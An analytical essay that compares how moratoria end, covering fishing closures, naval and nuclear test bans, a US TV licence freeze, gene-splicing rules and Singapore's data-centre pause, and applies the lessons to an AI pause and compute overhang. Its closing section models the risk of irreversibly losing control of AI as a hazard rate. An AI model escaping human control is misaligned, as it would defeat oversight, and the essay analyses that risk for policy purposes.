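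Norman and Schlenker estimate that passing the bill would have raised current world oil consumption by 2 percent. They also estimate that the debate alone led people to burn an extra 8 million tonnes, even though the restriction never took effect. The effect is far smaller than in the Phoenix Islands, presumably because the tightest limits were decades away and applied to one country. New oil production also takes time to start, while tuna boats can move to a different area quickly.

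A temporary ban should give an oil owner less reason to hurry than a permanent one, because the owner will still have the oil when the ban ends. Fishers who share a fishing ground lack that assurance, because someone else may catch the fish they leave behind when it reopens. A ban there can therefore encourage people to rush both before it begins and when it ends.

### Fishing for a future quota

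Most catch share programmes base quotas at least partly on past catches, so once boat owners suspect a programme is coming, each extra tonne they land is worth more to them than its price at the dock.

Suppose ten boats land 100 tonnes each from a common limit of 1,000 tonnes, and officials will divide all future quotas by this year's catch. An owner who lands 110 tonnes will get 11 percent of the quota instead of 10, which is another 10 tonnes every year. If those extra tonnes cost $1,500 each to catch and sell for $1,000, the owner loses $5,000 this year. But if quota rents for $300 a tonne, the extra 10 tonnes bring in $3,000 a year, and the owner is ahead within two years. The other nine owners can make the same calculation, and if all ten spend more to land the same 1,000 tonnes, each still ends up with 10 percent.

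This is a race, because one boat's larger catch record reduces the others' shares. To discourage it, US regulators announce a control date and warn that fishing after that date may not count towards a future share. The National Marine Fisheries Service (2013) set March 1, 2013, as the control date for trawlers in the Gulf of Alaska while the regional council was still considering whether to divide the catch.

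New England's scallop fishery shows the uses and limits of a control date. Some boats had limited permits, but anyone could obtain a general category permit. Regulators excluded boats with general category permits from the reopened grounds in 2000. According to the National Marine Fisheries Service's *Fisheries of the Northeastern United States; Atlantic Sea Scallop Fishery; Amendment 11* (2008), 181 of these boats landed scallops in 1994 and more than 600 did in 2005. The agency set a control date of November 1, 2004. According to the notice, *Fishery conservation and management*, the date would help to distinguish established participants from speculative entrants.

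The New England Fishery Management Council then used the control date in its preferred entry rule. To qualify, a boat needed a permit in at least one year between March 1994 and the control date, and landings of at least 1,000 pounds of scallops. Under the council's *Amendment 11*, qualifying boats received individual quotas.

The control date gave the council a cut-off more than three years before the final rule came out in April 2008. If catches up to 2008 had counted, owners could have spent those years building a record. It is less clear that the date kept people out. More than 600 boats landed scallops in 2005, after the date, although some were surely fishing for the income and not for a future quota. Showing that the date deterred newcomers would require counts of new boats just before and just after November 2004. The date also came after a decade of growth, so many recent arrivals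 already had a record.

Owners also have reason to doubt that a control date will hold. NOAA Fisheries says in a fact sheet that councils may later choose a different date or none at all. An owner who expects the date to move may keep fishing in the hope of earning a quota, and if enough owners do this, they form a group with an interest in moving the date. Owners may also have time to act before a date takes effect. In a later scallop case in the northern Gulf of Maine, National Fisherman reported that the council asked for a control date after fishing and switching between permits had already increased. The date would take effect only when the government published it, possibly not until March, so owners had some warning.

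If officials planned to divide access after a moratorium according to use before it, they would create the same problem by encouraging people to fish, drill or build more before the ban starts. They could avoid this by basing the shares on a period before anyone had proposed the ban, but that would shut out people who had started more recently for reasons unrelated to the ban.

### A date that everyone can plan for

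When competitors know the date a ban will end, they can have boats, crews and permits ready for that day without paying to keep them ready long before it. An uncertain date makes staying ready more expensive. Suppose an owner spends $2 million a year to keep a boat and crew ready, and the ban has a one-in-five chance of ending each year. The ban would last five years on average, so staying ready throughout would cost an average of $10 million.

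| Value of being ready on the first day | Known end date | One-in-five chance each year |
|---|---|---|
| $5 million | owner prepares for the last year and spends $2 million | owner does not prepare |
| $15 million | owner prepares for the last year and spends $2 million | owner stays ready throughout and spends $10 million on average |

If the prize is $5 million, staying ready for a year under the uncertain date costs $2 million for an expected return of $1 million, so the owner stays away. If the prize is $15 million, the expected return is $3 million a year, so the owner stays ready for as long as the ban lasts. Uncertainty therefore discourages queuing for a modest prize but can make the queue for a large one longer and more wasteful. An uncertain date also deters people only if officials give less notice than people need to prepare. Alaska's eleven days' notice for snow crab was too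 short to build a boat, but two years' notice would in effect make the date fixed.

Ending a moratorium without notice also causes problems. Crews and processing plants can't plan their return, and anyone who learns the date early gains an advantage. A fixed date is fairer in this respect, but it may come before the problem is solved. Canada would have reopened a collapsed cod fishery if it had ended its moratorium after two years, as first planned.

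A conditional ending ties the date to the ban's purpose. Its effect on preparation depends on how easily people can tell that the condition will soon be met. If the condition is a published count of young fish, owners can follow the figures and start building when the count gets close. If it is a judgment by officials, owners have more reason to lobby. Owners may also try to get the condition met, either usefully, by leaving more fish in the water, or harmfully, by pressing scientists for a higher estimate. The main drawback is that a conditional ending can lead to a dispute like the one over northern cod, or to a ban that lasts indefinitely because nobody can agree to end it.

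The New England monument is a rare case of a commercial fishery reopening by surprise. Some in the industry may have expected President Trump to lift the ban, but they could not easily have predicted that he would do so on June 5, 2020. Lynham found no increase in catch or in the proportion of fishing that took place inside the monument. Tuna boats did about 0.6 percent of their fishing there before the closure and 0.4 percent after the reopening. President Biden restored the ban 16 months later. The lack of a surge fits the idea that people can't prepare for a reopening if they don't know its date, but there was so little to catch there that a reopening announced years ahead might not have caused one either.

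The Phoenix Islands could provide a better test. The Global Seafood Alliance's *Researchers find that the Phoenix Islands Protected Area did not meaningfully boost tuna stocks* reports that Kiribati, having lost income from fishing permits, announced in late 2021 that it might reopen the area. Boats have fished heavily there before, but if the closure added few tuna, they would find few more than when they left.

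### Would AI companies act before a deadline?

A company that expected an AI pause could start a large training run early or release a model before the pause began. If the rules limited each company to a share of the compute it already held, it would also have a reason to buy chips beforehand, much as boat owners fish to qualify for a quota. An uncertain end date might discourage preparation less in AI than in fishing, because staying ready costs less. Chips meant for training can run existing models for customers in the meantime, while a boat in a closed fishery may earn nothing.

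The European Union's AI Act gave companies a reason to release general-purpose models before August 2, 2025, because models on the market before then had two more years to meet the new obligations than later ones. A cluster of releases in July 2025 would be weak evidence that companies hurried to beat the deadline, because they release new models often. Internal schedules showing that a company had moved a release forward would be much stronger evidence. For chips, strong evidence would be orders that rose before a purchase limit took effect and fell afterwards, while buyers not subject to the limit kept ordering at their usual rate.

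## What happened when moratoria on weapons and technologies ended?

Bans on weapons and technologies end less often than fishing closures do, and researchers have measured the aftermath less closely. The results varied widely after the five bans examined here ended. Navies went back to building battleships, and the United States and the Soviet Union set off more nuclear bombs than ever. The number of US television stations more than tripled within two years, biologists resumed their experiments under safety rules, and Singapore allowed only four new data centre projects.

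A burst of activity after a ban can come from pent-up demand or from strategic rivalry. A broadcaster that has waited four years for a licence wants to build a station whether or not anyone else does, which is pent-up demand. A government that tests a bomb because its enemy has just tested one is acting out of rivalry. To tell them apart, we can ask what each party would have done if the others had stayed out. Timing also helps, because pent-up demand should produce a burst soon after the ban ends and then fade as the backlog clears. Rivals respond to each other and often start before the ban is over.

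| Ban | Before | After | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| New battleships, 1922 to 1936 | 15 large warships under construction in the US alone in 1921 | 13 under construction or on order in five countries in January 1937 | Japan refused to renew the treaties |
| Nuclear tests, 1958 to 1961 | 55 tests in 1957, 116 in 1958 | 178 tests in 1962 | the Soviet Union resumed testing |
| New US television licences, 1948 to 1952 | about 50 stations in early 1949 | about 350 stations in early 1954 | the regulator finished a new channel plan |
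| Some gene-splicing experiments, 1974 to 1976 | technique about a year old | no useful count | scientists and officials agreed on safety rules |
| New data centres in Singapore, 2019 to 2022 | about 770 megawatts approved in roughly five years | about 80 megawatts awarded in 2023 | the government held a competition for a fixed amount |

### The battleship holiday

In the Washington treaty of 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to scrap many of their battleships and, with a few exceptions, to start no new ones for about ten years. The treaty also limited battleships to 35,000 tons each and set a ratio between the fleets, which allowed Japan three tons of battleship for every five allowed to Britain or the United States. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, the British and Japanese welcomed the pause in building but objected to the ratio. A second treaty, signed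 in London in 1930, extended the pause. Its text, in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, bars the parties from starting replacement battleships from 1931 to 1936, although France and Italy kept the right to build some that the first treaty had allowed them.

The ban interrupted a race that was well under way. Arms Control Wonk (2012) recounts how Charles Evans Hughes, the US secretary of state, opened the 1921 conference by offering to scrap 15 ships under construction and 15 older ones, 846,000 tons in all. During the ban, navies put their money into smaller ships. They built more and more cruisers at the 10,000-ton limit until the 1930 treaty restricted those too. Italy understated the weight of some of its ships.

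Countries resumed building large warships before the ban ended. *Battleships Building*, a newspaper report from December 1935, dates the "new era" to France's *Dunkerque*, begun three years earlier, and adds that Italy had since started two ships of 35,000 tons each. France designed the *Dunkerque* partly to counter a new class of German warship, and Italy was responding to France. Germany had not signed the naval treaties, so even perfect compliance would not have prevented this series of responses.

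Britain and the United States waited for the end date but prepared in the meantime. *Statement by President Roosevelt* (1937) quotes a British minister who said in July 1936 that Britain had already ordered two battleships so that work could begin as soon as the treaty allowed. Work on both began on January 1, 1937. The US Congress had voted money for two ships in June 1936, on condition that another signatory started building first. On January 8, Roosevelt told the navy to go ahead, citing the British orders and a new French ship.

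That condition suggests rivalry, because Congress was willing to go without new battleships if everyone else did. But there was also some pent-up demand. The 1922 treaty had scheduled replacements from 1931, and the 1930 treaty had postponed them, so both navies had ageing fleets. Roosevelt pointed out that three American battleships would be more than 26 years old before the new ones were ready.

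Shipbuilding did not surge until 1938. Roosevelt's list comes to 13 battleships under construction or on order in five countries, fewer than the United States alone had been building in 1921. Shipyards started seven battleships in 1937, five of them British. The building programmes from 1938 were much larger, but by then governments were preparing for war and would have wanted more ships under any treaty.

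The powers also began to compete on the size of their ships. In November 1937 Japan secretly began building the *Yamato*, which weighed over 60,000 tons and carried 18-inch guns. Japan would not tell the other powers what it was building. *Naval Expansion*, a newspaper report from April 1938, describes how Britain and the United States then gave notice that they would abandon the limits of 35,000 tons and 16-inch guns. At that point the race was destabilizing in the sense used here, because it was breaking down the remaining rules.

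It is hard to blame the race on the treaties' expiry, because rivalry caused them to expire. Japan invaded Manchuria in 1931 and announced in December 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty in two years. EBSCO's *London Naval Treaty* attributes the refusal to renew to Japan's resentment of its second-class status. Costlow's *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary* (2022) argues that arms control mostly endorses decisions governments have already made. From 1919, for instance, Britain had told its armed forces to budget as if no major war would come for ten years. If Costlow is right, the holiday lasted while governments did not much want battleships, and its end did little by itself to cause the race.

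The historian Joseph Maiolo gives arms races a larger role. Trachtenberg (2011), in *ISSF Roundtable 2 13*, summarises Maiolo's book *Cry Havoc* as arguing that the arms race of the 1930s was a self-perpetuating force that helped drive the world to war. On that view, a ban that held could have done a lot of good. But Maiolo starts his story in 1931, more than five years before the holiday ended, so on his account the expiry didn't cause the race either. The expiry explains only the timing of Britain's decision to start two battleships on New Year's Day.

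### Thirty-four months without American or Soviet tests

In August 1958 President Eisenhower offered to stop testing nuclear weapons for one year from October 31, when talks on a permanent ban would begin, unless the Soviet Union resumed testing. The moratorium had no treaty and no inspectors. In his *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (1958), Eisenhower complained that Soviet tests had continued after the talks opened. The Soviet tests stopped on November 3, and neither country tested again for almost three years.

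The yearly figures in the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally* show a rush on both sides of the halt.

| Year | All tests | Soviet Union | United States | Britain and France |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 55 | 16 | 32 | 7 |
| 1958 | 116 | 34 | 77 | 5 |
| 1959 | none | none | none | none |
| 1960 | 3 | none | none | 3 |
| 1961 | 71 | 59 | 10 | 2 |
| 1962 | 178 | 79 | 96 | 3 |
| 1963 | 50 | none | 47 | 3 |

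The United States carried out 37 of its 1958 tests in Nevada in the last seven weeks before the halt, much as tuna boats hurried to the Phoenix Islands. This rush inflated the 1958 total, which makes it a poor baseline. Testing still surged in 1962, to about 50 percent above the 1958 total and more than three times the 1957 total. From 1959 to 1962 the four countries carried out 252 tests, or 63 a year, slightly more than in 1957. So the halt may have postponed tests more than it prevented them. But testing had been growing fast, from 24 tests in 1955 to 55 in 1957, and without a halt the total might have been higher.

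The end of the American ban did not set off the surge. The United States and Britain extended their halt to December 31, 1959, and Time magazine reported that the Soviet Union promised not to test until somebody else did. Two days before the deadline, Eisenhower's *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* (1959) declared that the United States would be free to resume testing but would give notice first. Neither side tested for 20 months after the ban expired, so its expiry was not enough to start a race.

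The Soviet Union announced on August 30, 1961 that it would resume nuclear testing, and did so on September 1. *An Account of the Return to Nuclear Weapons Testing* (1985), by William Ogle, a physicist who ran the test division at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, gives the American side of what followed. The Soviet Union fired 45 shots in 65 days, including 14 above a megaton and the largest bomb ever set off.

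Most of the experts quoted in Time's *The Atom* thought the Soviet test series had needed at least a year of preparation. The US intelligence estimate in the U.S. Department of State's *Implications of the Soviet Resumption of Nuclear Testing* (1961) was that the Soviet Union had been preparing its test sites for many months as a contingency, and had probably decided to use them only in late July. Both could be true, because a government can prepare to break a ban before deciding whether to do so.

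The United States had prepared too, though less thoroughly. Los Alamos ran small safety experiments during the halt that released little or no nuclear energy, according to its report *Hydronuclear experiments*. Ogle writes that engineers in Nevada built eight to ten sites that could handle full-scale explosions, partly under the cover of research on detecting other countries' tests. In May 1961 a senior official warned that disclosing any preparations might suggest the United States was not negotiating in good faith, and the weapons programme kept them quiet. But the programme had disbanded its organisation for testing overseas.

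Readiness then affected how soon each type of test resumed. The United States fired its first underground shot in Nevada on September 15, two weeks after the Soviet Union resumed testing, but did not resume atmospheric tests over the Pacific until April 1962. That delay, due partly to dismantled equipment and partly to President Kennedy's reluctance to resume atmospheric testing, helps explain why the Soviet Union carried out 59 tests in 1961 and the United States only ten.

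The two sides were clearly responding to each other. On September 3, Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, proposed a ban on tests in the atmosphere. The Soviet Union carried out two more tests within two days, and Kennedy ordered underground testing to resume. "What choice did we have?" he asked an adviser, in a conversation Ogle quotes. The later decision on atmospheric tests came after a panel led by the physicist Hans Bethe found, Time reported, that the Soviet Union was catching up in many areas. The race was also destabilizing, because atmospheric tests spread radioactive fallout over people in countries that had no part in it.

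According to the intelligence estimate, the Soviet Union resumed testing first partly because its technical needs had grown during the halt, above all the need to develop defences against missiles. This looks like pent-up demand, though a country needs such defences only because it has an enemy with missiles. The estimate also says the Berlin crisis almost certainly played a major role. East Germany had begun building the Berlin Wall less than three weeks before the tests resumed.

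Khrushchev gave his own reasons to the Indian prime minister a week later. The *Memorandum of Conversation of N.S. Khrushchev with the Prime Minister of India* (1961) records him blaming French tests, the dispute over Germany and the failure of disarmament talks, and complaining that his country was behind in the number of tests. He was trying to win over a critic, so his list may not show his real priorities. But his complaint about the number of tests was accurate. By the end of 1958, the United States had carried out 194 tests and the Soviet Union 83, according to the Arms Control Association's yearly figures.

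Both weapons bans kept countries in their existing ranking, and in both cases a country in a weaker position ended the ban. Japan was allowed fewer battleships than Britain or the United States, and the Soviet Union had conducted fewer nuclear tests than the United States. A country that is ahead loses less by stopping. With only two cases, this pattern could be a coincidence, and other countries that were behind, such as Italy under the naval treaties, were not the first to leave.

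### Nuclear halts that ended without a surge

The Soviet Union stopped testing again in August 1985, this time alone. It declared the halt over on February 5, 1987, because the United States had kept testing, and resumed three weeks later, according to the Federation of American Scientists. It did not rush to make up the year and a half of missed work. It carried out 23 tests in 1987 and 16 in 1988, compared with 27 in 1984, the last full year before the halt.

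France stopped nuclear testing in 1992 and resumed in 1995. It carried out six tests in 1995 and 1996 combined, the same number as in 1991 alone, then stopped for good and signed a permanent test ban. There was pent-up demand because French scientists wanted a last round of data before switching to computer simulation. Once they had it, they no longer needed to test.

These cases suggest that a backlog of wanted tests is not enough to cause a surge. The United States had kept testing during the Soviet halt of the 1980s, so it had no missed tests to make up when the Soviets resumed, and it carried out about as many tests as before. When France resumed in 1995, the United States and Russia continued their own halts. Relations between the superpowers were also improving, and new bombs differed less from old ones than they had in 1961. Any of these differences could explain why these moratoria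 ended more calmly.

### The backlog of television stations

On September 30, 1948, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) stopped granting licences for new television stations. Stations were interfering with one another's signals, and the FCC expected to fix its channel plan within months. The freeze lasted until April 1952 because the FCC also had to settle disputes over colour television, extra channels and educational broadcasting.

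The freeze did not apply to companies that already had permits, so the number of stations still rose, from about 50 in early 1949 to 108. The number of households with a television grew much faster, from about one million to about 15 million. Around 300 applications for stations were waiting when the freeze began, and about 700 were waiting by the summer of 1952.

The FCC ended the freeze with a plan that assigned more than 2,000 channels to nearly 1,300 towns and cities and reserved 242 of them for educational stations. The FCC dealt first with places that had no television. If only one company wanted a channel, it could get a permit quickly, and Denver had a station on the air that July. If several companies wanted the same channel, the FCC held hearings, which could take years, to compare their local ties, experience and programme plans. A company could not win a contested channel by building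 faster, so it spent its money on lawyers. Some applicants merged with rivals or paid them to withdraw.

The number of television stations grew by over 200 in 1953, compared with about 50 in 1949. There were about 350 by early 1954 and more than 400 a year later. Pent-up demand explains this surge well, because a company in Denver wanted a station to reach viewers there, regardless of what companies in Portland were doing.

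However, the backlog from the freeze was only part of the reason for this growth. When the FCC ended the freeze, it also added 70 ultra-high-frequency (UHF) channels to the 12 older ones, and without them many of the new stations would have had no channel to use. Television was also growing so fast that the country would probably have had several hundred stations by 1954 even without a freeze. There were far more stations after the freeze than before it, but there may still have been fewer than if it had never happened.

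Many of the UHF stations soon closed because most existing television sets could not receive them. The early stations had spent almost four years with no new competitors and had signed up the main networks. Being early did help television stations, but the decisive time to enter was before September 1948.

### Gene splicing under graded rules

In July 1974 a committee of American scientists led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to put off some experiments with recombinant DNA, which is made by joining genetic material from different organisms. The committee worried about bacteria with new toxins or antibiotic resistance, and about genes from viruses that cause cancer in animals. The request had no legal force, but scientists appear to have observed it.

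About 140 scientists met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 and agreed to replace the moratorium with precautions that increased with the risk. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these into detailed guidelines in June 1976. They set four levels of physical containment, from an ordinary laboratory to a sealed one, and required weakened bacteria for some work. They still prohibited the experiments that seemed most dangerous. The guidelines were binding on researchers with NIH funding but not on private companies.

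The technique was only about a year old in 1974, so there is no meaningful baseline for judging whether activity surged. Research expanded quickly after 1976, as it probably would have done earlier without the moratorium.

A race to make human insulin in bacteria did follow. Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, used a carrier molecule in 1977 before the NIH had approved it, and had to destroy the results. A Harvard group travelled to a military laboratory in England in 1978 to find the containment it needed. A team working with Genentech, a new company, won the race by building its gene chemically, which let it avoid the strictest requirements. The race put pressure on the safety rules, but the moratorium probably did not cause the race. The first team to succeed could have expected patents and perhaps a Nobel Prize even if Berg's committee had never written its letter.

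The NIH began relaxing its guidelines in 1978, mainly because the feared accidents had not happened and tests suggested that the weakened bacteria were safe. The rules are still stricter than they were before 1974. When the ban ended, biologists moved from one set of limits to another, which may be why its end is hard to find in the history of the field.

### Eighty megawatts in Singapore

Singapore has little land and imports nearly all its fuel, and by 2020 data centres used about 7 percent of its electricity. In 2019 the government stopped releasing state land for new data centres and barred companies from building them on state land they already held. It had approved 14 data centres in roughly five years, with a combined capacity of about 770 megawatts, or about 150 megawatts a year.

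The government lifted the pause in January 2022 and opened a competition that July for about 60 megawatts. Each facility could draw no more than 1.3 times the power that its computers used, which left little for cooling. Officials also judged what each project would add to the economy. The government received more than 20 proposals and chose four in July 2023: those from Equinix, GDS, and Microsoft, and a joint bid from AirTrunk and ByteDance. Together the winners received about 80 megawatts, roughly half of what the government used to approve in a year. In 2024 the government announced plans for at least another 300 megawatts.

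Most applicants got nothing, so demand clearly exceeded the limit. Like the quotas and the lottery that officials used to reopen fisheries, the competition determined who would get what before anyone started building. A company could gain by designing a more efficient facility, but not by starting construction first.

A count that covers only Singapore would miss the building boom across the strait in Johor, Malaysia, where data centre capacity grew from very little in 2021 to several hundred megawatts within about three years. Some of that capacity would have gone to Singapore without the pause. But Johor also had cheaper land and power, and demand for AI was rising everywhere, so it isn't clear how much of the boom the pause caused. Because the boom began before Singapore had awarded any new capacity, whatever share the pause did cause was an effect of the pause itself rather than of its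 end.

### Did rivalry end the bans?

In the weapons cases, the order of events suggests that rivalry ended the moratoria. France and Italy were building large warships years before the naval holiday ended, and the Soviet Union had been preparing its test sites for months before it broke the test moratorium. In the civilian cases, a regulator or scientific body ended the ban once it had a plan for what would come next, and no competitor had forced it to do so.

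But a ban can worsen a race it did not start. The Soviet Union gained a lead of 49 tests in 1961 because it prepared while the United States lacked its equipment for testing overseas. If both countries had tested all along, neither could have surprised the other in this way. The naval treaties also gave Britain a known date to prepare for, but it is harder to see how that did harm, since Britain announced its orders publicly.

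The surprise of 1961 also changed how the United States approached the next ban. Kennedy said that if the Soviet Union fooled the country twice, "it is our fault". When the two countries and Britain banned tests in the atmosphere in 1963, the United States committed to staying ready to resume them. Such readiness reduces what a rival can gain by breaking the ban first. It also lets both sides start testing immediately if the ban ends.

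### A search for technologies that sprang back

A ban may hold back the quality of a technology as well as the amount of activity. If inputs such as engines or chips keep improving during the ban, the resulting overhang could let designers catch up quickly when it ends. In late 2023 a researcher went through several hundred graphs of technological progress, taken from a database with 135 entries and from 21 case studies of sudden advances, to see how often this had happened. A clear case would show a steady trend, a pause with an outside cause, and then rapid growth back to the trend because the inputs had improved.

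The closest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 with the Second World War, and there was little more until 1963, when drivers began using jet engines that engineers had developed for aircraft. The record then rose very fast for two years, but did not quite return to the old trend. Progress in optical cables also paused and then fully recovered, but the pause had a technical cause rather than an outside one, because the next generation needed three improvements at once. Particle accelerators advanced in bursts as new designs replaced old ones, and their pauses had no outside cause either.

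The researcher also looked at alcohol, which the United States banned from 1920 to 1933. Americans drank less just after Prohibition than they had before it, even though factories in general had become more efficient. The cost of making alcohol would have been a better test of overhang, but those figures were not available.

The survey suggests several reasons why catching up is rare. Governments often extend temporary bans or replace them with other restrictions, as happened with recombinant DNA. Investors and skilled workers leave a field that might stay closed. And if the banned technology accounts for much of the demand for its inputs, those inputs improve more slowly during the ban. This was not a factor when record attempts by jet-powered cars stopped, because racing cars account for almost none of the demand for jet engines.

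Some readers offered the naval treaties as a counterexample. One calculated that the US aircraft carrier force, counting each small carrier as 30 percent of a large one, grew more than eightfold between the start of the Second World War and 1945. Aircraft had improved greatly while the treaties limited ships, so the new carriers were also far more useful than earlier ones. The researcher checked the available data on total naval tonnage and replied that they were unreliable, in places off by a factor of ten, and clearly showed such a pattern only for the United States. A naval historian added that the United States would have built many ships in any war with Japan. The treaties had also ended almost five years before that war began, a long delay if the buildup was a release of pent-up potential.

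A more serious objection is that long pauses with an outside cause are rare, so a search that finds almost no catching up may have covered almost no relevant cases. The search included hundreds of graphs, but most show technologies that nobody ever held back. Fewer than five may show a real pause followed by a full release.

The survey also measured whether a technology's performance returned to its earlier trend, not whether activity surged. The number of television stations rose steeply after the FCC's freeze ended, as did the number of nuclear explosions after the test moratorium, but those counts are little guide to whether the quality of televisions or bombs returned to an earlier trend. So the survey is weak evidence against a leap in performance and no evidence against a rush to build or test.

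### Bans that outlived their end dates

In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted to set commercial catch limits to zero from the 1985–86 season and planned to review the decision by 1990, but the limits are still zero. Ending the moratorium would take a three-quarters majority, and many members now oppose whaling on principle, whatever the size of the stocks. Norway used a formal objection to resume whaling in 1993, and Iceland followed in 2006.

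Japan left the International Whaling Commission in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters. The moratorium no longer bound it, but no surge followed. Its commercial limit for 2020 was 383 whales, while its research programmes had allowed it to take 637 a year, many of them near Antarctica. Whales had had more than 30 years to recover, but the market for them had shrunk, and few people in Japan still eat much whale meat.

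Other bans have also outlasted their planned terms. Canada's closure of the northern cod fishery was meant to last two years but lasted 32. In 1992 the US Congress halted nuclear tests for about nine months. The Arms Control Association's tally, last reviewed in October 2025, lists no US test since September 1992.

These cases matter because a study of what happens after bans end leaves out every ban still in force, and some of those would probably have ended without a race. If demand has faded, as with whale meat, few people push to lift the ban, so it stays in force and isn't counted. A ban on something that a rival badly wants is more likely to end, and more likely to end in a race. Races are therefore more common among expired bans than they would be if every ban expired on time.

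The bias can also go in the opposite direction. Officials may keep a ban because they expect a rush if they lift it, in which case the most dangerous endings never happen. Regulators such as the FCC also delayed reopening until they had a plan to divide up access, so their bans ended more calmly than they would have on the original date.

Suppose 40 moratoria end, 30 after officials have agreed on rules and ten because a rival breaks them. If three of the 30 and nine of the ten lead to races, the overall risk is 30 percent, but it is 10 percent after an agreement and 90 percent after a rival's violation. Five cases are far too few to estimate the real percentages, but how a moratorium ends is probably a better guide to what follows than the fact that it ended.

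## Would AI capabilities jump when a pause ends?

During an AI pause, factories would probably keep making chips, and researchers would keep having ideas. Companies would then have more of both when the pause ended than when it began, just as racing drivers in the 1960s had jet engines that earlier drivers lacked. If companies could quickly use this overhang of chips and ideas to build stronger models, capabilities would rise faster after the pause than before it.

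AI can progress faster after a pause and still be no further along than it would have been without one. Suppose the best models gain 10 points a year on some scale, stand still for a year, and then gain 15 points a year. They need two years after the restart to catch up to the level they would have reached without the pause, and until then they reach every level late. But the levels come closer together, so developers have less time to find the faults in one model before a stronger one arrives.

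### Spare chips and untried methods

A chip overhang builds up when the supply of computing power grows but companies are not allowed to use it for larger training runs. If the computing power in a company's data centres quadruples during a one-year pause, the company can then train a model with four times as many operations in the same number of weeks.

A methods overhang builds up when researchers find better ways to train models but can't yet try them on a large one. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) cites an earlier finding that the compute needed to reach a given capability fell about threefold each year between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, using a year of saved-up methods would have the same effect as tripling the number of chips. Combined with the fourfold growth in data centres, this would let the company train as if it had 12 times its old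 compute.

The rate may now be higher. MIRI's own analysis of models from 2023 to 2025 estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability fell 16- to 60-fold a year, including improvements made after the first stage of training. In the LessWrong discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress*, a reader objected that this result depends on a few models, such as Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose makers are widely thought to have used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Later models, the reader argued, could easily match them with much less. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts many AI tests on one scale, finds faster gains than earlier work, but its results are broadly consistent with that work.

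These rates come from years when companies were also training ever larger models, and research might slow down without them. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) points out that many new methods help little in small training runs and a lot in large ones. In his hypothetical example, a method improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a small run and by a factor of 4 in a run 100,000 times larger. Researchers limited to small runs might discard such a method, which would leave less overhang. But if they already knew that it worked at scale, they would get its full benefit in the first large run after the pause.

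### The argument of 2023

In 2023 thousands of people signed an open letter asking AI companies to pause their largest training runs for six months. Scott Alexander's *Pause For Thought*, published on Astral Codex Ten, summarised the debate that followed among people worried about AI. His argument about overhang was that a short pause might slow research on methods slightly but would not slow hardware progress at all. When the pause ended, companies would rush to use six months of better chips in one giant jump. He thought gradual progress was safer because people can find and fix problems in fairly simple systems first.

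Nora Belrose, an AI researcher in the debate, opposed a pause partly for this reason. In the passage Astral Codex Ten quotes, Belrose expected countries outside the pause to start catching up and political pressure to then make it hard to lift the pause gradually. Matthew Barnett, another participant, worried that a pause would last for years and then collapse, releasing a much larger overhang.

AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* treats the size of the jump as an open question and compares two simple models. In one, a company that resumes training catches up with where it would have been without the pause. In the other, it continues at its old rate, so a two-year pause delays everything after it by two years. The post puts the truth somewhere in between, and suggests narrowing it down by asking how much worse a very large training run would be today than the same run in a few years. If today's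 run would be nearly as good, companies are mainly short of compute and could catch up quickly. If it would be much worse, they also need experience that they can't buy, such as what they learn from a run a tenth of the size.

The same post gives the basis for the main reply to the overhang argument. Better models bring in revenue, attract investors and researchers, and speed up research. A pause would weaken these effects, leaving less money for chips. If the supply of compute doubled once during a year-long pause instead of twice, companies would have half as much compute when the pause ended.

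This reply is strongest for long pauses that also limit the use of AI. A company that could not train stronger models for ten years would surely order fewer chips. But in a six-month pause, data centres already under construction would still open, and a company with many customers would still want chips to serve them. The reply fails if the plan is for governments to keep building data centres during the pause.

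### A lab that restarts with four times the compute

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, calculates how fast a company would catch up under stated assumptions. He models one AI lab during what he calls the takeoff period, which starts when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when AI outperforms top human experts at virtually all mental work. Capability, F, rises from 0 to 1 over this period.

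The lab's compute, K, doubles every six months whatever the lab does. If a share x of it goes to capability research, capability grows at the rate

dF/dt = φ(F) × √(xK).

The factor φ(F) measures how much AI speeds up AI research, and it rises tenfold between the start and the end. Because of the square root, quadrupling compute doubles the speed of research. Without a pause, the period takes 18 months. Compute grows eightfold in that time, which makes research about 2.8 times as fast, and the help from AI multiplies that speed by ten. Progress is therefore about 28 times as fast by the end, and the lab covers the upper half of the range in the last three months.

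Now suppose the lab stops all capability research for the first 12 months. Its compute quadruples during the pause, so when it resumes with the same share, it works twice as fast as it would have at the same capability. This advantage shrinks over time, but Gan's equations imply that the lab is still progressing about 1.35 times as fast when it reaches the final level. It gets there 23.2 months after the pause began, instead of 18, so the 12-month pause delays it by only 5.2 months. Once research resumes, reaching the final level takes 11.2 months instead of 18.

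This lies between the two models in *Cruxes for overhang*. The lab makes up more than half of the lost time but still reaches every capability level later than it would have without a pause. By the standard used earlier for fisheries, this counts as a surge because progress is faster than at the same stage without a pause.

### What the pause adds and what it saves

Gan measures danger as a hazard, the chance per month of irreversibly losing control of AI if that has not already happened. Hazards add up over time, and a total of H gives a 1 − e^(−H) probability of losing control. For example, a total of 1.386 gives a probability of 75 percent.

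The hazard has two sources. State hazard comes from having a model of a given strength in use, so it builds up for as long as the lab stays at that level. Step hazard comes from moving to a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. In Gan's model, the total step hazard depends on how far capability rises and not on how fast, so a pause leaves it unchanged if nobody learns anything about safety in the meantime. What remains is a formula with two terms:

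change in total hazard = state hazard while waiting − state hazard saved after the restart.

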